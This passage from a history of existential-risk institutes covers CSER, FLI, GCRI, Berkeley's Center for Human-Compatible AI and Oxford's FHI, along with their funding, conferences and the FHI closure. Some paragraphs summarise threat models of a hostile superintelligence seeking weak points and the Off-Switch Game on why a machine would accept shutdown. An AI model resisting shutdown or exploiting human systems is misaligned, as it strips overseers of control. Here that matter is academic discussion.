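In 2018 a group at CSER published a more detailed scheme. The group's members were Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle, Julius Weitzdörfer, Ó hÉigeartaigh, William Sutherland and Rees, and their fields ranged from philosophy and disaster law to ecology and cosmology. For any threat, they ask which critical system would break down, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. After a supereruption, for example, the food system would break down, the damage would spread through the air, and governments might make things worse by failing to coordinate their response.

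Air would also spread the dust from an asteroid impact and the soot from cities burning in a nuclear war, so one safeguard could protect people against both of these and a supervolcano. Suppose, for illustration, that over the next century the chance of a worldwide loss of sunlight is 1 per cent from nuclear war, 0.1 per cent from a supervolcano and 0.0001 per cent from an asteroid, and that the food supply would collapse in half of these cases. The total chance of collapse is then about 0.55 per cent. If food reserves and crops that need little light halved the chance of collapse, the total would fall to about 0.28 per cent. Deflecting every asteroid would barely reduce the original 0.55 per cent, and preventing every eruption, if anyone could, would reduce it only to 0.5 per cent.

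Preventing nuclear war, however, would reduce it to about 0.05 per cent, much lower than the food reserves could. The older method is still right when a single cause dominates and people can do something about it.

The systemic method is also useful when nothing dramatic happens. Liu, Lauta and Maas note that historical studies show how a small shock can destabilise an already vulnerable society. Somebody looking only for huge hazards would miss this. They add that preventing a nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed humanity a few decades later.

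The method fits superintelligent AI less well. Unlike a volcano, a machine with hostile goals might search for the weakest point in the food supply, and it could look for a new weakness whenever people repaired an old one. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right about such machines, researchers have good reason to concentrate on the hazard itself. The method is more useful for nearer-term AI, because whether criminals or governments can do great harm with it depends a good deal on the institutions around them. Beard and Torres cite work on malicious use as an example of this wider view.

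The broad view also makes it harder to choose what to study, because if every system affects every other, almost any research can count as research on existential risk. Beard and Torres mention a proposal to set priorities by how many people and generations a danger affects, how soon it will arrive, and whether civilisation will have to face it in any case. Climate change scores highly on all three criteria, while self-replicating nanobots, a major fear of the 1980s, score poorly on the last two.

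### People who fit more than one wave

The three-wave scheme fits individuals less neatly. In their history, Beard and Torres count Rees among the concerned scientists who came before the field existed. He then co-founded a centre that they list among those effective altruists helped to create, and co-wrote the 2018 paper that they treat as a landmark of the third wave. He does not seem to have changed his mind along the way, since his 2003 book already covered both runaway technology and environmental damage.

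Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, then helped to write the CSER classification, and has since gone back to AI. Anders Sandberg came from the transhumanist mailing lists, and Owen Cotton-Barratt had helped to redefine existential risk in terms of expected value. With another colleague, they divided defences against extinction into three layers: preventing a disaster from starting, responding before it spreads across the world, and making sure that somebody survives the worst. Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt should belong to the earlier waves, yet they look well beyond the first cause of a disaster. Beard and Torres also include Bostrom's later paper on the "vulnerable world" in their section on the third wave, though they complain that he still thinks mainly about hazards.

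They anticipate the objection, noting that the waves are not schools or social groups, that many scholars have moved between them, and that no wave has replaced the one before. With those concessions, the scheme sorts papers reasonably well but reveals rather little about what a particular researcher believes.

The order of the waves can also mislead. *The Limits to Growth* modelled how population, food, industry and pollution affect one another thirty years before Bostrom defined existential risk. Beard and Torres describe the book, yet they present systemic thinking as the field's newest stage. It was new to the institutes, but other scientists had been using it since before *Extropy* appeared, and researchers such as Dasgupta and Sutherland brought it with them when they joined.

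### CSER in 2025 and 2026

CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute opened in November 2023 and also houses the Leverhulme Centre and a Centre for Human-Inspired AI, according to its *About*. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on the global risks and governance of advanced AI that CSER shares with the Leverhulme Centre, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*.

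CSER has found it difficult to keep a director. CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University who had run a research programme on planetary threats, would become director that July. *University of Cambridge*, the Future of Life Institute's notice of a $1 million grant, says the American institute's support allowed CSER to fund the director's post for a full five years. By November 2024 Connelly was leaving to become a vice dean at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor an initial term of only one year, from January 2025.

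S. M. Amadae then became director. In 2025, CSER advertised on Bright Network for an assistant to work with Amadae on nuclear war and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* still listed Amadae as CSER's director in 2026, and listed Stephen Cave and Rachel Adams as in charge of the Leverhulme Centre.

The Centre for Science and Policy's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists two current projects, one on extreme technological risk and another on extreme risks and the global environment. It names Charlotte Hammer, who works on health security, and Luke Kemp, co-author of *Democratising Risk*, among the members. Kemp, one of the sharpest critics of the transhumanist approach, therefore works at an institute started with Tallinn's money.

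CSER still relies heavily on gifts and grants. By June 2022 it had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Cambridge's fundraisers appeal for more in the university's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. When CSER advertised for Connelly's successor, it wanted someone who could "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". It hoped to make the directorship permanent if its new master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience succeeded.

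## American institutes founded after 2010

Most of the American institutes founded after 2010 were not part of a university. Two risk analysts started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a non-profit, in 2011. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI), also a non-profit, in 2014. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. None of the three institutes' founders were former Extropians, though several Extropians attended FLI's first conference.

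### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, the founders of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body for people who estimate how likely and how severe harmful events are. The institute's account of itself does not name a first donor. It operates as a project of a charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, which allows it to take tax-deductible donations without setting up a charity of its own.

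Baum is an engineer and geographer who lives in New York. In *Bio*, he lists the use of quantitative risk analysis on nuclear war and AI among his main contributions. This kind of analysis breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the probability or frequency of each one. Suppose a serious false alarm of nuclear attack happens once every two years, officers believe one in a hundred of them, and leaders would launch missiles in one in ten of those cases. The yearly chance of war by mistake is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk, so the analyst can look for the one that is easiest to change. But the estimate is weak because nobody has data on the last step, which has never happened.

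GCRI's early research also dealt with the aftermath of a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *OK, we survived the cataclysm. Now what?* covers questions such as what survivors would eat, how they would keep warm and how they would rebuild. Many of the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons had avoided this subject.

The name of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) can mislead, because most writers use "global catastrophic risk" for survivable disasters too. Baum (2015) told effective altruists that he and his colleagues use the term for catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to some meanings of "existential risk". His definition does not depend on anyone becoming posthuman, and GCRI's history of itself mentions no transhumanist connection. Open Philanthropy nevertheless listed the institute beside FHI, CSER, the former Singularity Institute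 and the transhumanist think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded, so at least one large funder already saw them as parts of one field. All of these groups were small, and the two largest each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

### The Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014) records that the Future of Life Institute opened on 24 May 2014 with a public discussion in a lecture hall at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tegmark taught. The actor Alan Alda chaired it. Two geneticists spoke about genetics, and Andrew McAfee of MIT spoke about the economic effects of technology. The physicist Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Jaan Tallinn discussed the long-term future of AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge,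 Massachusetts* (2014) lists Tallinn, Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna as the five founding members.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no paid staff at first. In an early description, reproduced in a Spanish directory of start-ups, the founders thanked Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, for seed money and referred readers to a talk Tegmark had given at the Singularity Summit for more about their ideas. This referral is the clearest documented link to the older transhumanist movement, since the Singularity Institute had started those conferences. Tegmark had also written a paper with Bostrom in 2005. Both connections concern risk, and FLI never had a programme on enhancement or uploading.

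The founders planned to do more outreach than research. They wanted to bring AI researchers together to discuss safety, and did so within eight months of the launch.

### The Puerto Rico conference

About 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015 for a conference on AI safety. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and CSER provided the money and organisational support, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). To encourage candour, the organisers excluded journalists and barred anyone from sharing a talk without the speaker's permission.

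Nine of the eleven members of the scientific committee were AI researchers or leaders of AI companies. They included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Tegmark was the only member from FLI. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, five of whom had taken part in the Extropians' discussions of the 1990s: Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg, Vinge and Yudkowsky. Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about machines that learn to recognise smiles, was there too, as were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google.

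On the first day of the programme, speakers covered the familiar subjects of law, the economy and the likely effects of AI on jobs. The next morning, Demis Hassabis and others discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. The organisers had asked them to leave the goals and ethics of such machines for an afternoon session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke there, with Vinge, Yudkowsky, Shane Legg and Murray Shanahan on the panel. On the last morning, speakers returned to law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone.

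In his talk, which the Future of Life Institute later put online, Tallinn asked people worried about AI to write code and build formal models, so that nobody could mistake their work for "post-modernist babbling". He asked AI researchers to stop arguing that prophets of doom have always been wrong, because that argument groups religious prophets with the Manhattan Project physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His example shows that a warning of the end of the world can be sober science, but it leaves open whether the warning about AI meets that standard.

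### The open letter

FLI released an open letter on 11 January (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), the signers observed that AI was improving steadily, and that once it became valuable, even small improvements would attract more investment. They hoped that AI might help end disease and poverty. They recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed possible research in computer science, economics, law and philosophy.

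The letter contains no mention of extinction, superintelligence or posthumans and no request that anyone slow down, so a researcher who disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything could sign it.

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by the day of its release, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Tom Dietterich, president of the main professional association for AI. The association printed the letter in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work led to most of today's AI.

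Those signatures mattered because most of the best-known warnings about superintelligence had come from outside AI research. An engineer could dismiss a philosopher or a former Extropian as someone who had never built anything, but it was much harder to dismiss Russell or Norvig, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. The signatures also made it safer for young researchers to choose the topic, because people who might later hire them had called it important.

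The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers saw a real technical problem in getting AI to do what people intend. They are little help in judging how likely a catastrophe is, because the wording was mild enough to win wide agreement. LeCun, for example, signed even though he has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity.

### Musk's donation and the 2015 grants

Four days after the letter appeared, FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, writes that the wide agreement among researchers moved Musk to fund the programme, quoting him as saying, "I agree with them". That cannot be the whole explanation, because Musk was already worried before the letter came out. He had spoken at the conference and was an adviser to CSER. The signatures probably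 did more to show him where the money could go than to persuade him of the risk. Most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme*, 2015).

FLI invited proposals for the first $6 million and received nearly 300. Musk's terms allowed FLI to spend only $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects awkward to fund. If $300,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, the same amount would be left unallocated in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly to solve this problem and partly because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

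On 1 July 2015 FLI announced that it would give about $7 million to 37 projects, roughly one applicant in eight, with an average grant of just under $190,000. Three teams would study how a machine could learn what people want by observing what they do. Others would work on AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of AI, and keeping weapons under human control. Dietterich's project was about how a system can detect that it is in a situation its designers never imagined. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whatever looked most promising later.

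The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* describes a $1.5 million award for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, the largest award it mentions and about a fifth of the round. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER, which is evidently the same money. Yudkowsky's institute also won a grant, for work by Benja Fallenstein on aligning superintelligent systems with human values. Existing institutes did well, but most of the projects went to people outside them.

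Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the first applications. Open Philanthropy considered the grant program the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. It was pleased with the result but also published its complaints. It found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's poll of reviewers had suggested. FLI also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions then withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might partly explain why few projects dealt with deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. This was a serious gap, because nearly all the leading AI systems of the following decade used that method.

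### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell received about $340,000 from FLI's grants. In Puerto Rico, Tallinn had used Russell's example of a self-driving car programmed to reach its destination as fast as possible. Its passengers will arrive sick, with the police behind them. Adding a speed limit does not help much, because the car will still accelerate and brake as hard as it can. A machine will often set any variable its goal omits to an extreme value. The Singularity Institute had argued the same about superintelligence, but an engineer could check Russell's version against an ordinary program.

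The Center for Human-Compatible AI dates its launch to 29 August 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave it $5,555,550 over five years, about $1.1 million a year. Russell had estimated that with full funding he could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. His seven main collaborators were professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, six in computer science and one in psychology. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused than Russell on risks from AI, but they gave the centre a 50 per cent chance of both spending at least $2 million a year and having a reasonably good reputation within two years.

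The first plans included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out a person's goals from their behaviour. The researchers also meant to study goals that use words with no exact definition, such as "health". The centre's connection with transhumanist groups is indirect, through the conference and the FLI grant, and neither its launch notices nor Open Philanthropy's grant page mentions a link.

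An early paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, shows the approach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell put the first version online on 24 November 2016, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. They asked why a machine would ever let people switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or wait and let the human decide. If the human knows the value of U and stops only harmful actions, then

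E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the highest expected value the robot can get by deciding alone. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 1. If it waits, the human allows the action only if it is good, so the expected value is 5. A robot with the same goal as the human therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

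That reason disappears if the robot is certain about U, and it weakens if the human often makes mistakes. The robot must also care about the human's preferences, which Yudkowsky thought was the hardest part. The paper was still useful because it turned an argument about disobedient machines into a problem that computer scientists could extend or dispute.

### Universities and non-profits compared

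FLI's founders moved much faster than CSER's. FLI announced its grants less than fourteen months after its launch, while CSER took almost three years to bring in its first postdoctoral researchers. FLI did not have to fill academic posts, and it relied on volunteers. Open Philanthropy thought this kept costs low but was somewhat risky. It also thought the grant round would have run more smoothly with more planning and a less compressed schedule.

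A non-profit can also hire whom it likes. The Singularity Institute could employ Yudkowsky, who never went to university, whereas the panels that chose FHI's staff included philosophers from outside the institute. But a small charity has no permanent posts to offer, and it can shrink quickly. After two colleagues left the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), only Baum and Barrett remained on the team in 2023, according to its *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, September 2024* (2024).

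The greatest difference is in access to donors. Only a small part of James Martin's gift to Oxford reached FHI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) what its *Finances* calls a "major unconditional contribution", which FLI did not have to share with other departments. The watchdog site InfluenceWatch values the gift at $665.8 million, though the price of a cryptocurrency can change a great deal before anyone sells it. Part of the gift became an endowment, which gives FLI the kind of security people usually expect from a university.

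Universities gave their institutes credibility, which the non-profits had to get elsewhere. FLI got it from Tegmark's professorship, its scientific advisers and the thousands of people who signed its letter. Baum and Barrett drew it from the standards of an existing profession. The Singularity Institute had none of these sources in its early years, which is partly why Tallinn had looked for support at Cambridge.

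A university centre can also start quickly, as Berkeley's did. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority early in 2016, and Russell's centre opened that August. He and his main collaborators already had permanent posts, and he had a donor willing to pay for five years. It also helped that his proposals were recognisably computer science, because reviewers had turned CSER down for European money partly on the grounds that existential risk was not a traditional discipline. CSER's delays therefore had more to do with a new subject and a lack of money than with being at a university.

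Two later American organisations began inside universities, and neither was led by philosophers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, under a former head of an American intelligence research agency. At Stanford, a professor of medicine and a historian of technology led the Existential Risks Initiative and taught first-year students about preventing human extinction. Before 2016, the British institutes were mostly university centres and the American ones mostly non-profits, but this national difference soon disappeared.

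Not every new centre for beneficial AI focused on existential risk. In the week that Berkeley's centre opened, the University of Southern California announced one that brought engineers and social workers together to use AI on social problems (Khan, 2016, *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*).

### From research to campaigns, 2025 and 2026

In Puerto Rico Tallinn had called politics "a very blunt instrument" whose side effects usually outweigh its intended effects. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since made politics its main business. FLI's *Our history* records that it was already campaigning in 2017, when it gathered 3,700 scientists in support of a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons and made *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons. It still funded research, with a second round of AI grants in 2018 and a $25 million programme on existential risks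 in 2021. Its best-known campaign came in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a pause in training any AI system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The Future of Life Institute's demands have become stricter since its 2015 open letter, which called for more research and set no limit on what companies could build. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. A second declaration, in March 2026, opposed replacing people with AI and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

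FLI's other recent work is just as political. In March 2026 the governor of Florida directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. That September FLI joined six governments and several international bodies in sponsoring a forum in New York, where ministers called for talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. FLI says its recent grants include money for journalists who report on AI companies and for a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists FLI's 2024 spending as $17.4 million, more than twice the 2015 grant round. FLI had always done outreach, but its audience has changed from AI researchers to voters and governments.

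GCRI has not changed in a comparable way, though it has become smaller. It ended 2024 with its "smallest team ever", according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Website At gcri.org*, and Barrett had moved to an advisory role. Its recent projects include conventional research, such as a survey of experts on how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In July 2026 Baum (2026) wrote that the United States faced two fundamental threats, extreme catastrophe and political change such as the loss of democracy. The emphasis on political change is new for Baum, who has spent his career on extreme catastrophe.

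Russell's centre also still publishes technical research. Its 2025 work includes a study of when an AI system should act alone and when it should ask an expert for help, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. This resembles the off-switch problem, except that the system must decide whether a question is worth the expert's time.

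## Effective altruist money, growth and closure at Oxford

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded Russell's centre at Berkeley and was the biggest donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in the institute's last years. It spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its methods come from the effective altruism movement, whose first members wanted to relieve poverty and disease in poor countries. One of the movement's two main founders was already working with FHI.

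### Toby Ord and Giving What We Can

Toby Ord took up the cause of poverty after reading an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that most people would ruin a coat to pull a drowning child out of a pond, so they should also be willing to spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. According to Ough, Ord looked for the most cost-effective charities, found that they treated neglected diseases in the developing world, and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he talked for five hours with Will Crouch, a graduate student who later took the surname MacAskill. The two went on to found Giving What We Can, whose members give 10 per cent of their earnings to charities they judge effective.

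Ord also did some of the research behind the pledge. In what Sandberg calls a key early paper, he showed that health programmes in poor countries differ enormously in how much they achieve for the same money, so a donor who ignores the differences can easily lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit. Ord had meanwhile co-written FHI papers on human enhancement and on errors in calculating the risk of catastrophe, so he was working on both poverty relief and existential risk several years before the two fields had a donor in common.

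Sandberg says effective altruists took the idea of existential risk from FHI, and FHI took from them the habit of choosing research that would not otherwise happen. The two groups also worked together on the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should set priorities and handle technologies with unprecedented risks.

### From poor countries to the far future

Singer argued that distance is morally irrelevant, and longtermists hold that when people live is irrelevant too. Suppose £1 million given to a health charity saves 200 people, at £5,000 each, while the same sum spent on research reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the research saves eight lives on average, and the health charity is much better. If the 500 trillion future people Carl Sagan estimated also count, the research saves 500,000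 lives on average.

The one-in-a-billion figure is the weak point, because nobody has measured how much a research grant changes the chance of extinction. If the true figure were one in a million, the research would save an average of 8,000 people now alive, and a donor would not need longtermism to prefer it. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have similarly argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

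Their paper was published by the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened at Oxford in 2018 to study philosophical and economic questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. Hilary Greaves was its founding director, and the economist Eva Vivalt succeeded her. Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* describes the community of philosophers and economists that Greaves had built. GPI also published criticism of longtermism. David Thorstad, a member of its staff, argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* that believing humanity is in great danger may give people less reason to put existential risk first.

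In a simple model, let r be the chance of extinction in each century, the same for ever, and let v be the value of each century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is

V = v × (1 − r) / r

If people removed all the risk from the present century, the value of the future would rise to v / r, a gain of v, the value of one century. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future's value would rise from four centuries' worth to five, and at 1 per cent, from 99 to 100. The gain is not astronomical in either case, because the dangers of later centuries remain.

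Bostrom's argument that safety outweighs almost everything else must therefore also assume either that existential risk will eventually fall to nearly nothing or that later centuries will be worth far more than ours. Ord accepts something like the first assumption, since he wants humanity to reach lasting safety before it decides what to do with its future. This hope is reasonable, but it is a forecast about politics and technology, and no moral theory can establish it.

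Longtermists kept several transhumanist ideas. They think technology could give humanity a future much longer and larger than its past, and many are interested in settling space and in minds that run on computers. Greaves and MacAskill cite Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* in their main defence of longtermism. But Ough also traces it to the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome, neither of whom came from the transhumanist movement.

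Longtermists dropped the personal hopes that had drawn many people to the Extropians. A longtermist need not want to live for centuries, have their body frozen or altered, or see anyone else become posthuman. Sandberg has said that 1990s transhumanism gave rise to the rationalist community around LessWrong, which then gave rise to effective altruism. Many members may have come to effective altruism that way, but Ord and MacAskill's collaboration began with Singer's question about poverty.

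### Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI

FHI's known income from its main sources totalled about £4.2 million up to 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the second gift as the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. The gift included £6 million up front, with further money for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy lists eight awards to FHI, totalling about $20.4 million.

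| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Biosecurity | $115,652 |
| 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training | $12,250,810 |
| After July 2018 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| February 2020 | Doctoral places | $939,263 |
| 2021 | Research scholars, over two years | $3,121,861 |
| November 2021 | Administration | $400,000 |
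| Not stated | Survey of economists | $30,000 |

FHI used the money to grow, reaching about 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, ran the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore the institute's subjects. A separate scheme funded Oxford doctoral students in fields from law to zoology. A biosecurity team advised governments, and an AI governance group led by Allan Dafoe became the largest in the institute.

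FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. Sandberg blames the faculty, which could process only a few appointments at a time and later stopped them. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, with the last part conditional on successful hiring. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, which is 70 to 75 per cent of the maximum at the exchange rates of those years. Open Philanthropy may therefore never have paid out some of the "unspent" money. Because the last part depended on hiring, the faculty also cut off some of FHI's income when it stopped FHI from hiring.

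Open Philanthropy gave FHI more than the former Singularity Institute had received by July 2022, and over three times its first grant to Russell's Berkeley centre, but much less than it gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Future of Life Institute received far less from Open Philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki, it was given $250,000 over two years in 2018 and another $100,000 later. Good Ventures, the foundation that shares Open Philanthropy's donors, also records the $100,000 grant. Open Philanthropy gave GPI £2,395,000 in two grants some time after February 2023. These sums cover different periods, so they show only the rough scale of each institute's support.

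### Did the donors choose the agenda?

Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted and says it let FHI expand as its members thought best. The 2018 award was somewhat more restricted, as it was for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest shares were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity researchers and the AI governance team.

However, FHI had already chosen these subjects by 2016, so Open Philanthropy's large grants expanded an existing agenda. The grants probably had more effect on which parts of it grew. FHI could not have built its largest team in AI governance without money for that work, and a subject that appealed to no rich donor would have stayed small even if the arguments for it were good.

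The donor and the institute were also close. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 grant for Open Philanthropy, had worked at FHI a few years earlier. He understood the research better than an outsider would have, but he was likely to share its assumptions. Open Philanthropy set the amount of the later grant to the Research Scholars Programme by combining the judgements of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, so the decision still lay with people who supported the movement.

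None of this shows that a donor told FHI what to conclude, but researchers may avoid a conclusion because they think donors will dislike it. Cremer and Kemp said they encountered this fear when they wrote *Democratising Risk*.

### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

When the paper came out in December 2021, Cremer wrote that it was the most emotionally draining one she and Kemp had ever written. The published version was the 28th. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had sought out as likely sceptics. She wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some people told them that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or did not dominate the field, and then tried to stop publication. According to Cremer, these people were mostly afraid of offending funders. Senior scholars also warned privately that criticising leading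 effective altruists could make it impossible to get money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources.

Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether the warnings were justified. She credited many effective altruists with reading the paper carefully, disagreeing politely and improving it. But she thought the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with the movement. Others had thanked her and Kemp in private and asked not to be named.

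MacAskill replied that he was sorry they had gone through this and that he would like to fund, or otherwise help, detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another defender thought the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked which serious critics, apart from those in this case, had suffered for what they wrote. A group of anonymous critics answered that examples would naturally be few, because frightened people do not publish.

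That answer is logically sound, but it makes a shortage of examples useless as evidence for either side. Cremer's account is better evidence, though it is one-sided and she names none of the people who put pressure on her. It shows that some people who depended on the donors feared them, but not that any donor punished a critic. Open Philanthropy had funded FHI's research scholars, and Cremer was one of them, so its money had probably helped to support her while she criticised the field. Even a mistaken fear can distort research, because someone who decides not to write a paper never finds out that the fear was wrong.

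In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described existential-risk research as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". She had proposed more varied funding, protection for whistle-blowers, and more say for ordinary members over how funds were distributed. The notes to an interview with her on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) link to one reply, titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". That is a fair point about who may decide how Moskovitz spends his fortune, but it does not answer the worry that people in a field with one main donor will hear too little disagreement.

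### From the freeze to the closure

The faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money in 2020. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the ban came late in the year and shocked staff. The ban was not complete, since the faculty sometimes relaxed it after negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's 2021 award for research scholars went through the university. The $400,000 for administration later that year went through a separate charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

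People began to leave FHI. In 2021 Dafoe's group became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape what Sandberg calls the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. By June 2022, when the senior administrator Tanya Singh left, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. It had also moved to Trajan House, an office building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

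That summer Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made a fortune from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, seemed likely to rescue longtermist projects. He was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes from his base in the Bahamas, and many people at Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth. Ough reports that Ord was one of the few who seemed reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed in November 2022 (Ough dates this a month early), and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers. The fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of people associated with it.

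In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, along with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Staff asked the university about FHI's future and learned nothing, because the university would discuss it only with the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work.

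Senior staff had been looking for a solution. They considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept charge of research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university, though they were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. They suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, but Ough gives no evidence for this beyond their suspicion.

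Late in 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the institute's coming closure in March 2024, when a university technician came to collect his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Why it closed

The participants give different reasons, and most of them are compatible.

| Explanation | Who gives it | What it leaves unexplained |
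|---|---|---|
| Slow and rigid faculty bureaucracy | FHI's closing statement, Sandberg and Bostrom | Why GPI lasted longer in the same faculty |
| FHI's own lack of cooperation | Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former academic manager | What changed in 2020, after he had left |
| Poor management by Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt's letter of August 2021 | Whether better management would have satisfied the faculty |
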